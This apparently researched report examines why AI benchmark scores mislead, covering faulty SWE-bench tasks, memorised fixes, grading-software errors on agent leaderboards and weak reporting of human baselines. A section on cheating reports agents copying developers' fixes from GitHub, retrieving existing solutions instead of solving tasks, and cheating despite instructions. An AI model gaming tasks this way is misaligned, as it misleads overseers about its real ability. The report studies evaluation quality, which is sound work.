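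This differs from OpenAI's account. Its engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and its agents in 4.1%. The samples may explain part of the difference, because a random sample includes tasks that models pass easily. Dan and colleagues, who also looked at every task, put only 34 (4.7%) in the equivalent category, so the independent audit's high rate may also reflect a stricter standard for test coverage.

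### How a model scores 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

A model can still pass a broken task, so scores above 70% are compatible with OpenAI's estimate that 30% of tasks are broken. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%.

Even if Mythos 5 solved every sound task, at least 10 of its 80 points, or about 75 tasks, came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. The real number is probably higher, since no model is likely to solve every sound task. If Mythos 5 solved 90% of them, it earned 63 points that way and must have passed 58% of the broken tasks to earn the other 17.

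Low-coverage tests can explain only some of these passes. By the engineers' count, 34.1% of tasks are broken, so a model can earn at most 65.9 points from sound tasks. Passing every task whose main fault was low coverage would add 9.4, for a total of 75.3. The remaining 5 points, or about 37 tasks, must have come from tasks with a different main fault. The same calculation with the agents' counts leaves nearly 4 points. A model can pass some of these tasks legitimately, by guessing the detail that the tests require or inferring it from the project's conventions. Some may also have low-coverage tests as a secondary fault, because engineers could give a task several labels.

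The model may also have memorized the fix, because developers train models on public code, which includes these projects and their later versions. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. When prompted by another model about Verified tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini could do so from a task's ID alone.

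Strict tests are especially misleading when models have memorized fixes, because a weaker model that remembers an arbitrary name can pass while a more capable model that has never seen the fix fails. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and at least about 12 percentage points of that score came from the 82 tasks in which OpenAI found faults.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such memories are. Their experts showed a model each Verified issue a piece at a time, without the code, and checked whether its replies contained details they had not yet revealed. Every model they evaluated gave such details on more than 65% of tasks and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

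Disguising the code by renaming, reordering and rewriting parts of it, without changing what it did, lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise left scores unchanged on tasks newer than the models, which is good evidence that it removed familiar cues rather than simply making the tasks harder. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it judged contaminated. The top ten submissions' scores on Verified then fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, and by more than 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours.

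OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. But an agent with internet access can look up a fix instead. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the developers' solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. When they blocked access, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes equal nearly 16% of the benchmark, so copying can inflate a score by more than the 10 points at issue here. It isn't publicly known how much copying, if any, happened in the runs that scored 80%.

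Some developers try to correct for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screens Verified and Pro for problems that its models seem to have memorised, and leaves those out of its headline scores. This helps only when the screen detects the memorised problems. It also makes scores harder to compare, since each developer may exclude different tasks.

### How corrections change scores and rankings

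Yu and colleagues measured how much low-coverage tests had inflated scores on Verified. They added tests for code that the original tests never ran, then used models to generate plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used a similar method and rejected 26.8% of passing patches. However, its new tests rejected any patch that behaved differently from the original fix, so some of the rejected patches may have been valid alternatives.

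Aggarwal and Hu made the opposite correction. They had a model loosen the test requirements that the issue didn't support, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix, and 61% passed. If all the new passes were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 points, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

Those gains are an upper limit, because a looser test also lets wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these newly passing patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a closely related case.

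The two corrections partly cancel out. Stronger tests lower the top 30's scores by an average of 14.6 points, while looser ones raise them by up to 9 points in the median case. A leaderboard score can therefore be roughly right even though the grader makes many mistakes in both directions. The ranking can still be wrong, because each correction affects some agents more than others. Passing better tests also doesn't establish that a project would want the code, as METR's study of maintainers showed.

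On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Most of the failures on the old version were evidently not due to a lack of ability. Part of the rise in scores comes from the repairs, many of which added a detail that the agent previously had to guess.

Similar audits of other coding benchmarks have changed scores just as much. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query. The grader runs the model's query and a stored one, and compares the results. An AI agent tested each stored query against the database, and experts checked every fault it reported. The audit found errors in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those that could be checked in Spider 2.0-Snow. One question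 was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its stored query also counted kindergarten.

Jin and colleagues then took 100 items from the larger BIRD set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and retested 16 agents. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The agents moved five places on average. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. Before the corrections, the ranking on these 100 items had matched the ranking on the full set well (0.85). The new order is also uncertain because the sample is small, but the old order is clearly a poor guide to which agent writes the best queries.

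Unlike the models on MMLU's disputed questions, the database agents disagreed with one another on the faulty items, so correcting those items changed the agents' ranking. Some agents had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the stored queries, and they lost points when Jin and colleagues corrected the queries.

Tests can also fail to run. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated a study in which models had seemed to reject far too many correct programs. For one of the study's benchmarks, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, the published code defined the tests but never called them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 that the benchmark listed as buggy. When Farrag called the tests, all 252 failed, and so did 26 of the 533 programs listed as correct.

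Farrag asked six models to explain and fix any fault in programs that the original scoring had marked correct, and they rejected 20.3% of them. After an audit of the labels, the rate was 16.0%. He then checked the disputed programs against their written requirements and found 79 more that were defective, which lowered the rate to 5.9%. The three rates cover slightly different sets of programs, and the last check favours the models because it concentrated on programs they had rejected. Even so, many of the apparent false alarms were real faults that both the benchmark and the first audit had missed.

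### Why three reviewers per problem were not enough

The 2024 reviewers may have caught most of the faulty problems and still left a substantial number behind, because the original benchmark had so many. About 32% of the problems survived their review, and OpenAI later found at least 16% of the published set to be faulty. Faulty survivors therefore made up about 5% of the original problems (0.32 × 0.16). If all of the discarded 68% were faulty, the reviewers caught 68 of every 73 faulty problems, or 93%. If only half were, they caught about 87%.

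OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked reviewers whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. They had no specific question about whether wrong solutions would pass too, only a general one about other major issues. They also allowed a problem through if the tests might miss "some unusual solutions". What seems unusual depends on which solutions a reviewer can think of, and the reviewers had been given the developers' fix. A test that calls `get_annotation` can seem natural to someone who has just read a fix containing `get_annotation`.

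The auditors in 2024 didn't have any attempts by models to examine. A competent patch that fails is a concrete example of what the tests reject, but there were few at the time because the best systems solved only a third of the problems. Later auditors had many more. Dan and colleagues had one model compare each task's instructions with its tests, then had another examine failed attempts by strong agents. The failed attempts revealed problems in 39 tasks that the comparison had missed. In one, two agents had reported a program's name as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample".

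Model-assisted review also misses some faults. OpenAI's agents identified low-coverage tests less than half as often as its engineers did. Models raise false alarms too. One of Aggarwal and Hu's two judges, working alone, flagged 18% of the sound tasks, compared with 4% when both had to agree. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks, most often rejecting the claim that the instructions gave away the solution. Human and model-assisted review each find faults that the other misses, so there is good reason to use both.

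Newer benchmarks still have these faults. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the projects' history. The change moved OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But *TestJack* (2026) classed the prompts of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified.

A more direct check is to have someone attempt the task. Each time Dan and colleagues' engineers corrected an instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the developers' fix. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The engineers' work took 404 hours, or about two hours for each flagged task. The same check before release might well have caught the problem with pylint-4551, because an engineer working only from the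 issue would have had little reason to name a function `get_annotation`.

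## Recomputing agent leaderboards from their logs

A benchmark with correct answer keys and well-written tests can still produce a wrong score if the software that runs them fails. Agent benchmarks are especially prone to this because agents act over many steps. A question-answering benchmark compares one reply with one stored answer, whereas an agent that changes flight bookings may query and edit a database many times while talking to a customer. To judge the result, the grader needs more than the agent's closing message because, as Anthropic points out, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

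Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes several ways errors can arise. The grader may run only if the conversation ends in a particular way. A single model call passes through several layers of software, and each may log it. Some graders replay the correct solution in the agent's own environment, which can add entries to the agent's record. Developers also release new versions of a grader while scores from the old version stay on the leaderboard.

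Liu looked for such errors by recomputing parts of two public leaderboards from their published logs, without running any agents. The leaderboards were HAL (the Holistic Agent Leaderboard), which researchers at Princeton University maintain, and τ²-bench, the company Sierra's test of customer service agents.

### Conversations that never reached the grader

HAL includes τ-bench Airline, an earlier Sierra benchmark with 50 tasks in which an agent handles flight reservations for a customer played by a language model. HAL ran nine models on it with two scaffolds, the software that runs a model as an agent. The Tool-Calling scaffold was specific to the benchmark, while the Generalist was meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involve consulting or changing the database, the Generalist scored 30%, 13 percentage points below Tool-Calling. A reader could reasonably conclude that general-purpose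 agents are much less accurate than agents built for a specific benchmark.

The real cause was the grading software. τ-bench calculates a result only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer ends the conversation. The Generalist often sent one closing message and exited before either happened, so the grader never ran and the software recorded a failure. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

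Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded conversations. The Generalist's score rose to 43%, which closed the gap:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
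| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

The regrading reversed the order of the two scaffolds only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models. Most of the remaining gaps are too small to be strong evidence of a difference, since each Generalist score comes from 40 to 82 conversations. With 82 conversations, the margin of error on a score of 40% is about 11 points. Across the 27 runs with either scaffold, the regrading reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons, or 14%.

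Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark passes these as long as the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent could pass without helping the customer. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passing conversations on those tasks contain the required change, so they were clearly false fails. The correction makes the comparison between scaffolds fair, but 43% is still not a good estimate of how often the agent did its job.

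Leaving out the ungraded conversations would also have produced a wrong score. If the grader ran in 51% of the Generalist's conversations on these 41 tasks, the agent passed about 59% of the graded conversations (0.30/0.51) but only about 27% of the ungraded ones (0.13/0.49). That score would have been 16 points too high, whereas the published score was 13 points too low.

### Doubled costs and the grader's own actions

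HAL also reports what each run cost. Its logging software often recorded the same model call in two layers, and the cost calculation added both. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, and correct in 46. HAL lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when the real cost was $74.99, and either price is plausible for 50 airline tasks. The doubling depends on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it changes which agents look like good value.

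The third error on HAL affected the records of what agents did. To work out the correct final state, τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution through the same software that the agent used. This adds the replayed actions to the agent's list, and HAL published the list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete reference solution. Anyone who studies these records or trains a model on them is therefore partly using the reference solutions.

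The two kinds of action are also hard to separate. For the first report, in September 2026, Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, and so missed 73 Generalist conversations where they appeared in the middle. Liu later posted a correction.

### Old runs under new graders

When τ²-bench's developers improve the grader, evaluators can use it to regrade saved conversations instead of running the agents again. Liu found that regrading can change rankings even when the developers handle the update properly. Version 1.0.1 corrected the grading of banking tasks, and its release notes warned that earlier scores were not comparable with new ones. The correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth and reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 submissions.

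An earlier version had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its release notes listed the changes but included no warning that they affected comparisons. When Liu regraded 800 saved conversations, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

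The largest error affected telecom tasks. Some of these runs have no simulated customer, so the agent works alone and also uses the customer's tools. The regrading command identified these runs by checking for one agent name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and the replayed actions that needed them failed. The command issued warnings but continued, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, in one case from 99% to 17%.

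### The maintainers' response and the limits of the study

Liu reported the errors on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors in HAL and had added notices to the leaderboard by early October. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, but the original scores, costs and records remain in place. By November 3, the τ-bench and τ²-bench developers had neither replied nor adopted a volunteer's fix for the telecom error.

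The study covers only two leaderboards. Liu expects similar errors in others because their software is built the same way, but has not surveyed them. The regrading also ran without the simulated customer. On Generalist conversations that the benchmark had already graded, the regrading matched the original verdict 84% of the time, and almost all the disagreements were passes that became failures. The corrected 43% may therefore be slightly too low. None of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger, so the leaderboards are still useful as rough guides.

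### Passing by doing nothing

Liu took the benchmarks' grading rules as given. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined the rules themselves and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

- **Task validity.** An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test. Developers should specify the versions of tools, clear away data from earlier tasks, keep agents isolated from the answers, and use an automatic reference solver to show that each task is possible.
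- **Outcome validity.** A pass should mean that the agent completed the task. The requirements depend on the grader. A string match should accept equivalent wording, and a comparison of final states should accept every valid result and check for unwanted changes elsewhere. A model judge needs evidence that it is accurate and consistent.
- **Reporting.** Developers should publish their data and code, estimate the effect of known flaws, give statistical uncertainty and include suitable baselines.

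Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

On τ-bench Airline, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, and it passes if the database stays the same. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. A score of about 38% is not evidence that an agent understands the airline's rules, although the impossible tasks still test something, because a real agent can fail them by giving in to the customer.

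Flaws in other benchmarks also had large effects. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its tests varied too little. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, understated one agent's score on its browser section by 28 points because changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks.

### Correct work recorded as failure

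τ-bench Airline also has faulty tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did relatively worse. They used these patterns to write instructions for two model judges, which reviewed the transcripts, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

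Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 models by the share of tasks each solved on all five attempts. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the researchers left out the faulty tasks. These figures imply that the models had consistently solved fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. Like other audits that start from failures, this one was less likely to find false passes, so 40.0% may be too high.

The HAL team's December 2025 post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains how Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Replacing HAL's own scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Manual grading raised it to 95%, as the team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth whose dataset was no longer online.

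Some of the grading errors came from a statistical rule. The team had run each task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval based on the three results. When all three were identical, the interval was a single number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Nobody noticed while the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got close enough to a correct answer for rounding to matter.

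HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, 95.5% from manual grading and 77.8% from automatic grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code has only an automatic score, 62.2%. The fair comparison is between the automatic scores, which are about 16 points apart. Using Opus's manual score instead would give a gap of 33 points, but manual grading might have raised Sonnet's score too. The leaderboard also lists a cost of $87.16 for the Opus 4.5 run with Claude Code and $168.99 for a run with HAL's scaffold. Claude Code may have halved the cost, but a ratio so close to two could also come from double counting.

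### How computing resources change the score

Two agents can receive different scores because one ran on a more powerful computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. Under the strictest limits, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended allowance, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. With no limits, only 0.5% did, and the model scored 6 points higher.

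Fewer crashes explain only part of the increase. Raising the limit to three times the recommended allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The extra resources let the agent use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages. Neither score is simply the correct one, because the limit affects whether the benchmark favors economical agents or those that can use more resources.

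The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with suspicion unless the setups are documented and matched.

Even that threshold may be too low for single runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of at least 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so two equally good agents could differ by 4 points by chance. Averaging four runs of each agent would halve this standard deviation but would not correct for a difference in hardware.

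### Runs in which the agent cheated

An agent can also pass a task by breaking the rules, which is a false pass if the benchmark is meant to measure ability. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

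These rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because cheating depends on the opportunities a task offers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the transcripts of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The models' average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

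A score therefore needs a stated rule for such runs. The coding-tool company Cursor found that on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful runs instead of working it out. Its score could be any of the following:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count those runs as passes | 87.1% |
| Count them as failures | About 32% |
| Leave them out | About 71% |
| Run the benchmark again with the shortcuts closed | 73.0% |

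Cursor reports the 87.1% and 73.0% scores, and the other two are calculated from its 63% figure. Counting the runs as failures is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how often an agent completes a task within the rules. But it greatly understates the model's ability, because the model solved many of the same tasks when it had to work out the fix itself. A new run measures ability best, though it costs more. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell even further in the new run, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

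The rule also has to define cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if the rules explicitly prohibit it or if it falls outside the task's stated scope. It uses a model to search transcripts for such actions and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since the model may miss some cases.

### Inexpensive checks on grading software

Liu argues that reporting one extra number beside each score would have exposed each of the errors on HAL and τ²-bench. For the Generalist, that number is the share of conversations that reached the grader. Readers who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would have known that the true score could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

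Evaluators should also state how many tasks they ran. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 334 of the 477, its reported score would be 70%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Before testing any model, evaluators can check that an empty answer fails and a reference solution passes on every task. This check would have revealed that an empty submission scores 38% on τ-bench Airline. If some tasks correctly call for no action, evaluators should include the empty agent's score on the leaderboard as a baseline. They should also run the reference solution through each scaffold they plan to use, because testing the grader directly would not have shown that the Generalist often failed to trigger it.

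Evaluators should also label each score with the version of the grader that produced it. τ²-bench now shows results from version 2.0 separately from older ones. After a regrade, evaluators can list every verdict that changed, and the software should stop if too many replayed actions give different results from the original run. This check would have stopped the telecom regrade before it printed a score. Two similar checks would have caught HAL's other errors. The first is to divide the total logged usage by the usage with duplicates removed, which gives exactly 2 when the software counts every call twice. The second is to label each recorded action as the agent's, the customer's or the grader's, which keeps the answer key out of the agent's record.

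Reading a sample of transcripts can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. If 49% of conversations never reach the grader, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 99.9% of the time, although the reader still has to notice that the grade is missing. A fault that affects 1% of transcripts has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample that size. Rare faults need much larger samples, so it makes sense to read extra transcripts from tasks with surprising results, such as easy tasks that strong agents fail.

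Models can read far more transcripts than people can, but their verdicts need checking against human labels. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 τ²-bench conversations in several ways. A model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of conversations. The agent made a forbidden change to the database in 11 conversations, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A short program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred.

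## Surveys of what evaluators check and report

Auditors found many of the faults in FrontierMath, SWE-bench and HAL long after developers began publishing scores on them. Other researchers have surveyed papers and safety reports to see how often evaluators describe their quality checks. Evaluators may run checks they don't mention, so these surveys are better evidence of what evaluators report than of what they check.

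### Human baselines in benchmark papers

Kang and colleagues, whose HumanVQA experiment varied how people saw images and questions, also examined the 101 papers behind the benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a software package for testing vision-language models. They used a language model to help find the relevant passages and checked every entry by hand. Fifty-two of the papers had no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, 28 omitted the number of participants. Only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

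In the experiment, viewing conditions changed people's scores by up to 24 points on a single benchmark, so readers can't tell how demanding most of these baselines are. The original studies may still have been careful. Kang and colleagues note that some published scores were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks. A score of 95% under generous conditions is fine for that purpose but a poor reference for deciding whether a model has reached human level.

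Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed a broader set of benchmarks for construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

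| What the paper contains | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability tested | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Five papers in six therefore gave readers no statistical help in deciding whether one model was really better than another. The choice of items was often weak too. In 12.3% of the papers, the developers used only readily available data, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. This can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles larger numbers.

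Bean and colleagues also show how a benchmark can measure two abilities at once. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is meant to test reasoning, but a model can reason correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake. They suggest having models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring software would evaluate.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers often had to use judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

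### How papers describe their human graders

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. They checked each paper for 20 details that another team would need in order to repeat or interpret the study, and counted any mention of a detail, however brief. They did not expect every detail to apply to every study, but thought most papers should report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

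Most papers stated how many texts people judged (85%) and how many people judged them (77%). Only about half included the instructions that the graders followed. Among papers with more than one grader, 51% reported how often the graders agreed. Only 9% gave statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none calculated in advance how large a sample they needed. Half of the papers that described their graders used experts, but Mei and colleagues accepted the papers' own descriptions of who was an expert. In 13%, the graders included the papers' authors.

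These gaps matter more as researchers use human verdicts to validate model judges. Half of the 284 papers used a model judge, and Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used people to check one. By their automated count, the share of papers on long-form text that included human grading at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

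### What STREAM asks developers to report

Missing details have more serious consequences when a developer uses a test to decide whether a model is safe to release. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is the most detailed attempt to fix this. Researchers from several policy and evaluation organisations wrote it after consulting 23 experts, including some from AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a model report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. The criteria for human baselines are:

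| Topic | Needed for half credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications, including experts' specific fields | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Results | A suitable statistic, such as the mean | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and important differences from the model's test |
| Testing conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the evaluator motivated people, the time they spent on a typical question, and any problems |
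| Reason for having no human baseline | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as an estimate of the cost |
| Alternative to a human baseline | Another way to interpret the score | Why the alternative is useful, and its main uncertainties |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recognises two main reasons for having no human baseline. Collecting one would be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, or it would be uninformative, for example because weaker models already score far above experts. The developer can then compare the model with a threshold set by a panel of experts or, if the model is not among the most capable, with a stronger model. Comparing models only with other models is risky, because each new model may look like a small step from the last even as the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous.

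Other criteria cover the answer key and the graders. Developers should explain who wrote the key, whether independent experts reviewed it, and what happened to ambiguous questions. If people grade the answers, the report should state whether they knew which answers came from a model and how often they agreed. If a model grades the answers, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with experts' grades.

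All of this has to appear in the model report, even if an earlier paper contains it. Developers can withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that publicly vouches for them. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a baseline of three poorly motivated experts as long as it described them honestly.

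### How three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and model graders, which leaves 23 to compare. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another eight were met only in part, and the remaining seven were not met by any report.

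Results for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The highest result for any one test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

For versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the others. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to select every correct option, whereas Gemini had to select only one. The added baseline therefore made Gemini look better than a matched comparison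 would have.

The easier format also hid progress between two OpenAI models. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

None of the reports included an example question, fully described how the developer had prompted the model, or clearly stated what results would have changed its conclusion about risk. Developers can partly redact an example question, and publishing one is much less likely to contaminate training data than publishing the whole test.

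All three reports came out before STREAM, so these results don't show that companies ignored it. Reed and colleagues helped write the standard, although they invited each company to dispute their assessments. No comparable study of 2026 reports appears to have been published, so it is unclear how much has changed. Even full compliance would cover only part of the evidence, because this version of STREAM applies only to benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

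### An expert baseline in a decision about risk

In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an expert baseline informed the risk judgement but did not settle it. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

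Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview, the *System Card* (April 2026), included a test that bears on the higher threshold. *Dyno Therapeutics*, a page in a set of third-party notes on the card, describes a biological modelling task supplied by the gene therapy company of that name. The task uses unpublished data, so the answers can't have been in models' training data. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology have also attempted it.

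The model's average result was above the 75th percentile of these people, according to *Section 2* of the same notes, which calls it the first model to nearly match leading experts. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. The notes' summary page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, attributes this conclusion to the model's lack of novel scientific reasoning, tendency to over-engineer, and poor judgement about feasibility. Experts gave a median rating of 2 out of 4 for how much the model helped them, and none gave the highest rating.

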